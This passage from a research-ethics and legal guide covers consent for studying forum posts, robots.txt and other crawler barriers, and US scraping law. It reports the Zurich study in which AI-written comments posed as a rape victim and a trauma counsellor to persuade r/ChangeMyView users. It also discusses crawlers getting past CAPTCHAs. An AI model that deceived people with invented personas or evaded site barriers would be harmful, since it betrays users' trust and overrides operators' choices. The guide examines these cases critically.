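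Requiring consent from every author leaves even fewer complete conversations. If each author independently has a 4.8 per cent chance of agreeing, both people in a two-person exchange will agree about once in 430 cases. Even with 53 per cent agreement, only about 4 per cent of five-person threads would be complete. Lobban and colleagues note that researchers can still study topics, word use and sentiment in incomplete threads, but can't analyse the conversations in context.

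An opt-out has the opposite problem, because it includes people who would have refused. Suppose 20 per cent of the 18,000 authors, or 3,600 people, would object if asked. If one in ten of them sees the notice and half of those act on it, 180 withdraw and the dataset still contains posts by 3,420 people who would have refused. Under the consent request, the team loses 13,536 people who would have agreed. Researchers can't choose a method just by comparing these two numbers, because losing willing authors damages the research, while including unwilling ones overrides their choice.

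### Choosing how to ask

| Method | What it secures | What it costs | How it skews the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each person's own decision | Time, and often most of the data | Favours active members who are easy to contact |
| Notice with opt-out | A way out for people who see the notice | Publicity, and work to remove posts | Loses few posts, but keeps those of people who missed the notice |
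| Notice afterwards | Openness, and perhaps a late chance to withdraw | Complaints, and possibly a revised dataset | Has little effect unless many people withdraw |
| Moderators' permission | The agreement of people who know the forum | Negotiation, and a possible refusal | Favours forums with cooperative moderators |
| Data donation | A clear choice, and a person's full history | Work for donors, and often payment | Favours committed people who are comfortable with technology |

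**Individual consent** is most practical when researchers single out a few people. A linguist who wants to quote twelve posts can write to each author and leave out anyone who doesn't reply. Asking can also carry risks for the researcher, who, as Sugiura points out, may have to reveal their real name to people on a forum about a sensitive subject.

An opt-out depends on people seeing the notice, and hardly anyone opted out on the British mental health forums or in Hudson and Bruckman's chatrooms. A notice posted in the forum for several weeks before collection gives active members a fair chance to opt out, but it will not reach those who left years ago.

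BigCode, a project that trained models on publicly available computer code, let programmers check whether its dataset included their work and request its removal. A mental health dataset would need a more private version, because a public lookup tool could let anyone enter a username and learn that it appeared in a collection of posts about suicide.

**Notice after collection** is more useful if researchers give it before they publish or train anything, because they can still remove a post completely. Once they have released the dataset, they can explain what they did but can give posters little choice about it.

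In **data donation**, users download their own posts from the platform and give them to a study, ideally after deleting anything they don't want to share. Donors can also fill in a questionnaire about their health, which would give a classifier better labels than subreddit names. But an archive may contain messages from other people who haven't consented, and separate donations rarely combine to form complete threads.

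A visible notice with an opt-out is usually enough when a team will analyse open posts in bulk and never release them. The team should ask each person for consent before quoting them, publishing a sensitive collection grouped by author, or using their posts from a private group. If it can't reach those people, it can often change the plan, for example by publishing statistics instead of the posts. An extremist forum can be an exception, for the same reasons as closed groups with something to hide.

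### Permission from the administrators of a weight-loss forum

Permission from moderators or administrators is not the same as consent from members, but they are often the only people a researcher can reliably reach. In autumn 2011, Grønning wanted to study a weight-loss forum with more than 3,000 members, and she asked the administrators first (*Being a good spy*, 2015). Anyone could register, but she decided to treat the forum as private because members used it for personal matters.

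The administrators approved the study, and Grønning posted a short notice about it. Within about an hour, some members had objected. One asked whether the administrators knew and wrote, "I don't like being surveilled." Grønning expanded the notice to say that the administrators had approved the study, and promised to observe for only one week and not to quote anyone. Most of the roughly twenty replies over the next day or so were positive, though a few members remained sceptical.

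She then found that a week was too short and that she needed quotations for a proper analysis. With the administrators' permission, she wrote to the people she wanted to quote and left out those who didn't consent, which made her paper thinner than she had planned. Later she wanted to write about the dispute itself. Seventeen members had replied to her, and about half of them agreed to let her use their words. Some never opened her message.

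Grønning concluded that it would have been better not to ask. She argued that her notice had worried people, while silent observation would have affected nobody as long as she disguised their words well. She also thought that researchers may sometimes wrong people slightly for the sake of important work. Other researchers have seen announcements do damage. Grønning cites a support group member who reacted to research by writing, "I will not open myself up to be dissected by students or scientists."

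Her argument is hard to dismiss for vulnerable groups, because a clumsy announcement can make people feel unsafe for no benefit. But she acknowledges that she gave too little information about herself and the study in her first notice, and the mood improved when she added more. The members were also partly objecting to being observed, and secrecy would have hidden that objection without addressing it. If distress at being told were enough to justify secrecy, the case for it would be strongest in the studies people would dislike most.

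The administrators' approval still gave Grønning legitimate access and reassured some members. But it couldn't show whether an individual wanted to be quoted, and it didn't release her from promises she had made to the members. She could have avoided breaking one of those promises by working out what data she needed before announcing any limits.

### AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers from the University of Zurich used several accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. They wanted to test how persuasive language models could be. One comment purported to come from a rape victim and another from a trauma counsellor, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The subreddit prohibited AI-generated comments.

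The researchers told the moderators months later, and the moderators informed the community in late April 2025. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

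The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset. The university's ethics committee had warned them that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The committee later said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

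Unlike researchers who only copy posts, the Zurich team changed the conversation by drawing people into replying to invented personal experiences. Under the Common Rule, intervening or interacting with people to obtain data makes a study human subjects research even if everything happens in public, so a US team couldn't have relied on the posts being open. Telling people afterwards also does less to repair the harm in such a study. A team that has only collected posts can delete them, but the Zurich researchers couldn't restore the time people spent arguing with made-up personas or undo any change of mind.

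This doesn't make every experiment on a forum wrong. Straub and colleagues described four published social media experiments to 499 American users, who on average found them somewhat acceptable but ranked participants' awareness of a study as the most important of nine design features. The Zurich team's deception was more serious than just failing to announce a study, because the ban on AI comments had given users who relied on it a specific reason to trust what they read.

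A team that only collects posts can repeat some of the same mistakes. If a subreddit forbids research without permission, the team shouldn't decide on its own that its subject is important enough to ignore the rule. It also shouldn't treat an ethics committee's approval as the community's agreement. The Zurich researchers had a better excuse for secrecy than most dataset builders, because telling people about the AI comments would have changed how they responded. Someone collecting posts written years ago can announce the project without changing what the posts say.

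## Technical barriers: what each does and whether crawlers obey it

Whoever runs a forum's server may have tried to limit what programs can take from it. Some limits are only requests, which a crawler can ignore, while others make the server withhold the page until the visitor passes a check. The table lists the common ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What the server checks | What a refused crawler receives | The usual wish behind it |
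|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, including crawl delays | Nothing | The page, if it asks anyway | Certain crawlers should avoid certain pages, or slow down |
| Rate limit | How many requests an address or account has sent | Error 429, "Too Many Requests" | Everyone should collect more slowly |
| Block on a name or address | The name a program gives, or its network address | Error 403, "Forbidden", or sometimes fake pages | A particular crawler or network should stay out |
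| CAPTCHA or browser challenge | Signs of a human or an ordinary browser | A test page in place of the thread | People may read, but programs may not |
| API key | A code that the platform issued to a registered program | Error 401, "Unauthorized", or a lower limit | Only known programs may collect, on the platform's terms |
| Login | An account's credentials | A login page | Only account holders may read |

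### Reading a robots.txt file

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website, where a crawler can download it before visiting any other page. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the current rules for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. An invented health forum might use this file:

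```
# Researchers: please write to the moderators first
User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: HealthStudyBot
Allow: /anxiety/
Disallow: /
```

- The line after the `#` is a comment. Programs skip it, but a researcher who opens the file will see it.
- `User-agent: *` opens a group of rules for every crawler that has no group of its own.
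- With `Crawl-delay: 10`, the forum asks those crawlers to wait ten seconds between requests. The standard doesn't define this line, so even a well-behaved crawler may skip it.
- `Disallow: /members/` covers every address that begins with that path. These crawlers may visit the rest of the site, because the standard treats silence as permission.
- The next group names two crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, whose archive of the web is a major source for AI training. The single slash matches every page, so the forum is asking both to stay away completely.
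- The last group addresses an invented university crawler. Both of its rules match a page in the anxiety section, but the longer, more specific rule wins. The crawler may read that section and nothing else.

A crawler with its own group in robots.txt follows only that group, so the ten-second crawl delay in the general group doesn't apply to HealthStudyBot. The administrator probably wanted every crawler to go slowly, so a considerate team would wait ten seconds between requests anyway.

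If a crawler requests a page under /members/, the server sends it even if robots.txt disallows that path. Koster and colleagues write that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization", and they warn that listing a path in the file makes its existence public. An administrator who wants to keep strangers out of the member pages needs to protect them with a password.

A crawler can also follow the standard exactly and still go against the site operator's wishes. If the server answers a request for robots.txt with an error such as 403, the crawler may treat the file as missing and visit the whole site, even though the error may come from a firewall meant to keep the crawler out. If the server fails and returns an error in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits.

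### Rate limits and server load

A site may limit crawlers because they cost money and slow the site down for its members. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses suggesting that crawlers account for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of website traffic. These analyses come from Akamai and Imperva, which sell protection against bots. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of AI crawlers overwhelming smaller sites much as a deliberate attack would.

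Suppose a volunteer runs a forum with 500,000 thread pages on one rented server. A crawler that requests ten pages a second finishes in about 14 hours, but the forum may be unusable for members in the meantime. With a ten-second delay between requests, the same job takes about 58 days. A researcher who downloads an existing archive adds no load to the server.

A crawl delay relies on the crawler's cooperation, whereas the server enforces a rate limit by counting requests and refusing any above the limit. The refusal often includes how long to wait before trying again. A crawler that then slows down has done what the operator wanted, because a rate limit restricts how fast crawlers may read and usually doesn't restrict who may read. Rate limits can also serve a commercial purpose, as when Reddit charged for requests above its free limits.

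### Blocks, challenges, keys and logins

A crawler normally gives its name with each request, so a server can refuse every request from "GPTBot". The server can also refuse requests from particular network addresses. An address block is harder to interpret than a name block, which clearly refuses a particular crawler. For example, a forum might block a whole university because one student's badly written crawler overloaded the forum's server.

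Some sites return fake content instead of an error. Liu and colleagues give the example of Labyrinth, a tool from Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. A research team that doesn't notice could fill its dataset with text that no forum member wrote.

The company that supplies a forum's block may also have chosen it, and the forum's owner might never have considered whether to block bots. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks by default any bots it classifies as AI agents on pages with advertisements, if the domain is new to the network.

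Blocking a crawler can be less precise than making a request in robots.txt. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, collects pages that Google may also use for AI, so a site that blocks Googlebot to prevent AI use also disappears from Google's search results. The site can instead disallow "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. No crawler uses this name, but Google treats the rule as an instruction about some AI uses of the pages Googlebot collects.

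A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out pictures of traffic lights. A browser challenge usually runs in the background and checks whether the visitor's software behaves like an ordinary browser. Both restrict how someone reads a page, and an operator may have added them to stop spam or an attack, so they are weak evidence that the page's contents are confidential. Even so, the operator has chosen to block automated visitors, which include research crawlers.

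An API key is also a form of permission. To get one, a researcher usually has to register, accept the platform's terms and sometimes describe the project. The platform can then see what each program collects and can cancel its key.

A login is the strongest of these barriers because the server doesn't send the posts to anyone without an account. But the privacy it gives members depends on who can get an account.

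### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the first large-scale controlled study of compliance with robots.txt. They collected anonymised traffic records from 36 websites at their university over 40 days in February and March 2025. The records covered about 3.9 million requests and included 130 bots that identified themselves by name.

The experiment compared a permissive baseline robots.txt file on one site with three stricter versions, each in place for two weeks. The first specified a delay between bots' requests, the second disallowed bots from most of the site, and the third disallowed them from all of it.

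Bots obeyed robots.txt less often when its rules were stricter. Compliance also varied by type of bot, and AI search crawlers, which fetch pages for chatbots to use in their answers, rarely checked the file at all. A forum that wants to keep crawlers out completely therefore needs the rule that bots are most likely to break.

The decline may be partly because the first rule, a crawl delay, is easy to satisfy. A bot that requests one page an hour complies whether or not it has read robots.txt, so its behaviour needs to be compared with a baseline. The three versions of the file were also used one after another on a single site, so a bot might have changed its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the rules.

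Impostors make the results harder to interpret, because any program can use another crawler's name. Kim and colleagues found traffic that probably came from bots posing as better-known ones. A site may therefore attribute requests to OpenAI that a stranger sent under the name GPTBot. Operators can help sites check by publishing the network addresses their crawlers use. Liu and colleagues examined 21 AI crawlers and found that the operators of nine did so.

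Bots that conceal what they are don't appear among the 130 either. If they are less likely to follow rules, the study overstates how well bots as a whole comply.

Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result by monitoring which AI crawlers visited their own test sites. Of the eight crawlers whose behaviour they could establish, seven respected robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Common Crawl. The exception was Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance. The two studies are compatible because large AI companies have reputations to protect and run only some of the bots. Liu and colleagues also found that various smaller AI-powered apps ignored the file.

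### How far restrictions have spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to large AI training collections. According to *terms.txt* (2026), its main result was that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text in those collections in April 2023 to more than 5 per cent in April 2024. By then, they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains.

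Popular sites reacted fastest. Liu and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of the consistently popular domains they studied had explicitly disallowed AI crawlers. The number rose sharply at first, then slowly, and some sites removed their restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals.

Counts from 2026 range from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent, largely because they cover different kinds of site. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, which Andrews wrote for Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, covers popular landing pages. *AI preferences and opt-out signals* is by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers far more ordinary sites, with 3.4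 million reachable domains in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

| Sites counted | Share with a restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that the IPTC crawled | 41.3% disallow CCBot | IPTC |
| 11,100 popular landing pages | About 40% block AI bots | Andrews |
| Czech domains | 3.82% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| 569 startup websites | 3.2% block at least one training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
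| German domains | 0.70% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |

A small hobby forum probably has more in common with Lawenda's sites than with the popular ones. Reddit, one of the popular sites, went further than most of them in mid-2024, when it changed its robots.txt file to disallow the whole site for crawlers in general. Reddit's user agreement allows crawling only within that file's limits, so uninvited crawlers were no longer allowed to collect anything. Counts of websites understate the effect of such a decision because Reddit, with its millions of subreddits, counts as one site.

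A robots.txt file can name a crawler without blocking it. In Mehri and colleagues' sample of startups, 98 files named GPTBot, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the pages tested. Startups want customers to find them, so they have little reason to hide their marketing. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found far more blocking among major domains behind a web-scraped collection of images and text. Of the domains whose files named "anthropic-ai", an Anthropic crawler, 97 per cent blocked it completely.

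These counts also miss blocks that operate outside robots.txt. The share of Cloudflare-protected websites that GPTBot reached fell from 35.5 to 29 per cent in a year, even though the bot was sending far more requests. Cloudflare linked the fall to more customers blocking it.

### One file for thousands of authors

Someone who posts in r/Anxiety doesn't control Reddit's robots.txt file. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the same point about people who hold rights in creative work. If the file blocks a researcher's crawler, the poster can't let it in, even if she wants her post in a mental health study. She also can't keep out a company's crawler that the file allows.

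Even people with their own websites may not know they can use robots.txt. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, and 59 per cent had never heard of it. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it did, though most didn't trust AI companies to respect it.

Often the website's owner didn't make the decision to opt out either. Lawenda compared opt-outs with the standard files that hosting companies and online shop platforms supply to their customers. These companies' defaults accounted for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on Czech sites and 71 per cent on Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries. When a company switched the opt-out on by default, it stayed in place on 60 to 95 per cent of its customers' sites, but at most 2.1 per cent of customers switched it on when they had to do so themselves.

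Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". A rule in robots.txt is therefore weak evidence of what a forum's administrators think, and even weaker evidence of what its members think. The lack of a rule is no better as evidence, since most owners keep the default, whether it allows or blocks crawlers.

Rules that name crawlers also miss many of the companies a site might object to. Longpre told 404 Media, in *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, that website owners can't go through hundreds or thousands of crawlers, so they block OpenAI most while "other companies are flying under the radar". In Lawenda's data, 20 to 42 per cent of sites that opted out by naming crawlers named only one company's crawlers. A university's crawler is likely to be even less familiar, so a forum whose file doesn't mention it has probably never considered whether to allow it.

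Other rules block people the site did not mean to exclude. Scholars use the Common Crawl archive to study the web, so a forum that disallows Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to avoid AI training also removes itself from their research. Lawenda found that 18 to 53 per cent of sites that opted out by naming crawlers blocked CCBot. A rule against every crawler also covers those run by web archives and academics, unless the site makes an exception for each.

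Domain lists drawn from Common Crawl missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler don't appear on them. A study of consent that used such a list to count objecting sites would therefore miss many of them.

Obeying robots.txt can also skew a dataset's contents. According to Lawenda's summary, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. If careful moderators are similarly more likely to restrict crawlers, a dataset built only from unrestricted forums will contain too much text from badly run ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the restricted forums for permission.

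### New ways to state preferences about AI

Site operators can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to visit, but they have no standard way to allow visits while limiting what happens to the text afterwards. The IETF set up a working group on this in January 2025, according to its *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a new robots.txt line called Content-Usage. A forum could write `Allow: /` followed by `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to tell crawlers that they may collect every page but that the forum would prefer them not to use the text for AI training. The forum could also set a different preference for each section. A change would apply only to pages that a crawler fetched after seeing the new file, so posts already in an archive would keep the old preference.

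Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories of use in their September draft:

- **AI training** means using content to adjust the internal numbers of a generative model, which produces text, images or other content.
- **AI use** means feeding content to a generative model when the user didn't supply it directly, for example when a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question.
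- **Search** means directing people to the original page, with a link and at most a short excerpt.

The first definition leaves out models that only classify, rank or score. If r/Anxiety could set `train-ai=n`, the preference would cover a general-purpose chatbot but not a classifier that detects signs of depression in members' posts, even though some members might mind the classifier more.

The draft treats a missing preference as unknown, whereas robots.txt treats a missing rule as permission to crawl. If two preferences conflict, the more restrictive one normally applies. Under Illyes and Thomson's proposal, a server could also send a preference with each page, so in principle a forum could let its members choose. But a thread usually contains posts by several people, and one preference would cover the whole page, so if one member objected, the forum would have to either apply the objection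 to everyone's posts or overrule that member.

The IETF group's deadline for the robots.txt proposal has slipped from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and both documents are still drafts. The minutes of a 2026 meeting record that the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary but made little progress between meetings. The September draft states that its contents do not reflect a consensus. Even if the standard is finished, each recipient would still decide whether to follow the preferences.

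Cloudflare has moved faster with Content Signals, a similar robots.txt line introduced in 2025. Lawenda found that it accounted for 81 per cent of Czech opt-outs, and Mehri and colleagues found the line on 4.6 per cent of the startup sites in their sample. Other signals are rare. Liu and colleagues found the "noai" tag, which a site can put in a page's code, on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

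The IETF draft's three categories don't depend on who is collecting the text. So a forum that wants to admit academics and refuse AI companies would still have to name each crawler separately, or leave a comment in its robots.txt file that researchers might not read.

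## What the law says about scraping past a barrier

No single US law governs scraping. A platform that objects to a crawler can sue under federal anti-hacking law, under copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, or for breach of contract. A crawler that is lawful under one of these can still be unlawful under another. European copyright law explicitly permits automated text analysis, with conditions.

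### Open pages and the hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access one has. Violating the act can be a crime, and the computer's owner can also sue.

Discussions of scraping law usually start with hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and said it was blocking hiQ's access. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from shutting it out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022.

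Between those two decisions, the US Supreme Court decided Van Buren v. United States (2021), the case of a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. It held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because liability depends on whether the gates to that part of the computer are up or down for a person, regardless of their reasons for going in. The Ninth Circuit then reasoned that a public web page has no gate. Nobody needs permission to read it, so the site's owner probably can't make reading it a CFAA violation by sending a letter that withdraws permission.

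By this reasoning, a crawler that read r/Anxiety while the subreddit was open probably did not violate the CFAA, even if Reddit had objected. A login changes the analysis because people then need permission, even if the forum gives it to everyone who registers. It is less clear how the reasoning applies to a CAPTCHA, which blocks programs but doesn't ask for a password. The Ninth Circuit ruled only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, which was enough for a temporary order, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow that ruling.

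In Sandvig v. Barr, researchers challenged the CFAA because they feared prosecution if they opened fake accounts on job websites to check whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. A federal judge in Washington ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the statute.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for users inside their Amazon accounts. Amazon tried to block the assistant and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, then sued, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

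Earlier law seemed to favour Amazon. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter then violates the CFAA. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever users had allowed. She barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

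The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026, concluding that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the technical basis for this conclusion. The browser on the user's own machine requests pages from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions and never contact Amazon's. The judges also refused to treat the assistant as the one gaining access, because the CFAA applies to people and the assistant is a tool. They were wary of reading a criminal statute too broadly, since Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

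The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in computer access law and to the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to regulate its users through its terms of service, and asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. The Ninth Circuit let the decision stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court.

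Most research crawlers couldn't rely on this decision, because they run on a university's server and contact the forum directly. The decision would be more useful in a data donation study in which volunteers run a program on their own computers to save what they have posted. Even then, the volunteers might be breaking the forum's terms.

### Section 1201 and robots.txt

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. It is separate from the ordinary rule against copying. A scraper violates it only if all of these conditions hold:

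1. The material behind the barrier includes a work protected by copyright.
2. The barrier "effectively controls access" to that work, meaning that in normal operation a visitor has to supply information or go through some process to get in.
3. The barrier operates with the copyright owner's authority.
4. The scraper avoids, bypasses or disables it without that authority.

A password on a members-only forum easily meets the second condition, but robots.txt does not, according to the judge in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, complained that OpenAI's crawler GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*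 (2025). According to Courthouse News, he also ruled that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention.

Ziff Davis tried again with more detailed allegations that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and then reconfigured the crawler to ignore them. Three days after the first ruling, Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed all of this was true and still rejected the claim. The files have no effect unless a crawler's maker chooses to obey them, and he thought it made no difference that reputable companies normally do.

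If the allegations are true, OpenAI invited website owners to rely on a request and then ignored it once it became inconvenient. That would be a serious breach of trust, and the ruling does not excuse it. A researcher who promises a forum's moderators that they will obey its robots.txt file is equally bound by that promise, whatever section 1201 requires.

Courts have disagreed about whether a site's failure to object counts as permission to copy it. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists several older cases relevant to the question. In Field v. Google (2006), a writer knew how to opt out of Google's stored copies of his pages but didn't, and the court treated this as permission to make them. In Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013), another court refused to treat the lack of a robots.txt restriction as permission for a news-monitoring company to copy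 articles.

### One browser challenge, two rulings

In July 2026, two federal judges considered Google's SearchGuard within eleven days of each other and reached different results. SearchGuard is a browser challenge that Google introduced in January 2025 to stop programs from scraping its search results. People's browsers pass it without their noticing, while programs that send queries in bulk usually fail it and get no results.

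SerpApi sells data from Google's results. Google sued SerpApi in California, alleging that it disguised its automated queries as human ones to get past SearchGuard. Reddit sued SerpApi in New York because Google's results include snippets of Reddit posts. Reddit also sued Perplexity, which allegedly used SerpApi's tool to find Reddit content for its AI answers. Reddit (2025) alleged in its original complaint that Perplexity's citations to Reddit had increased forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity to stop.

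| Issue | Google v. SerpApi, 20 July | Reddit v. SerpApi, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work | Google described results that only sometimes contained any | Reddit plausibly alleged that some snippets of posts were protected |
| Copyright owner's authority | Google mentioned licences but not their terms | Reddit described licence terms that required protection against unauthorised access |
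| Who may sue | Anyone injured, not only copyright owners | Anyone injured, not only copyright owners |
| Circumvention | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Result | Dismissed, with part of the claim open to amendment | Main section 1201 claims may continue |

Google's difficulty was that a page of search results is mostly links and facts about other websites. PPC Land reports in *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* that Google had said its results "often" came with an information panel that "may" contain copyrighted material, such as a licensed photograph. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims about results with no copyrighted content, because section 1201 doesn't protect those results. She allowed Google to rewrite the claims about the panels, but it would have to show that the photographs' owners had authorised SearchGuard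 to protect them.

SerpApi argued that snippets were too short for copyright protection. But Reddit could point to sentences people had written, and Judge Paul Engelmayer replied that the rule SerpApi relied on concerns names, titles and slogans of a few words, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. Reddit had also described its agreements in enough detail to make it plausible that Google ran SearchGuard with the necessary authority, which Engelmayer cited as a difference from Google's own case.

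Gonzalez Rogers held that SearchGuard did not have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material, Search Engine Journal reported, but Google lacked an adequate account of the works behind the barrier and of their owners' permission. The two judges therefore did not simply disagree about whether a browser challenge can be a digital lock.

### A lock that lets people through

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a barrier can't control access to a page that any person can read. Engelmayer disagreed. He compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock on a front door, which lets residents walk straight in but still controls access because it keeps other visitors out.

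The comparison is imperfect, because a house normally admits only a few people, while anyone with a browser can see Google's results. But the test under section 1201 is whether a visitor has to go through a process to get in, and a program does. An open forum with a CAPTCHA could therefore be public under the hiQ reasoning and still have an access control under section 1201. A researcher cannot assume that it is lawful to get a program past the CAPTCHA just because anyone can read the page.

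Forum posts also fit section 1201 better than Google's lists of links do. The account of panic attacks in r/Anxiety is an original piece of writing, so the woman who wrote it owns the copyright. To decide whether SearchGuard had the copyright owners' authority, Engelmayer looked at the licence that users grant Reddit in its user agreement and at Reddit's agreement with Google. He held that copyright owners need only authorise access controls in general, not each particular one. In law, the woman may therefore have authorised a Google system she has never heard of. The rule is workable for lawsuits, but a researcher can't use it to infer whether she minds being in a dataset.

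Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and asked whether they were enough for the cases to continue. Neither judge found that SerpApi had unlawfully bypassed SearchGuard. SerpApi and Perplexity can still dispute Reddit's account, and a later ruling could favor them.

Google filed a new complaint in August, alleging that Reddit had told it not to let others extract and sell licensed content (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that version too, on 9 November (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). She gave Google until 30 November to supply the missing details, or she would dismiss the case permanently. Schwartz stresses that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful (*Google Loses Another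 Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026).

### What section 1201 could mean for a research team

Statutory damages for violating Section 1201 are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of 500,000 forum pages as a separate act, the minimum would be $100 million. A judge must cancel the damages if a non-profit educational institution proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. A team that wrote code to pass a CAPTCHA would have trouble proving that.

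Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, including for research, may not protect researchers from a section 1201 claim. It is a defence to copyright infringement, and appeals courts disagree about whether a section 1201 claim needs any connection to infringement. The Ninth Circuit has held that it doesn't. In Reddit's case, Engelmayer declined to take a side because he thought Reddit had alleged such a connection anyway. A university in the Ninth Circuit could therefore be liable for how it obtained the posts, even if it had a good argument that it may analyse them.

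The US exemption for text and data mining, the analysis of large collections by program, doesn't fit forums well. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and one lets researchers at non-profit universities bypass locks on films and electronic books to analyse them. The university must have acquired the copies lawfully and must own them or hold a licence with no time limit, so a thread that a crawler copied after getting past a CAPTCHA would be unlikely to qualify.

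### Terms of service as a contract

hiQ's success under the CFAA did not save it from contract law. In November 2022 a district judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who created fake accounts. A month later, hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

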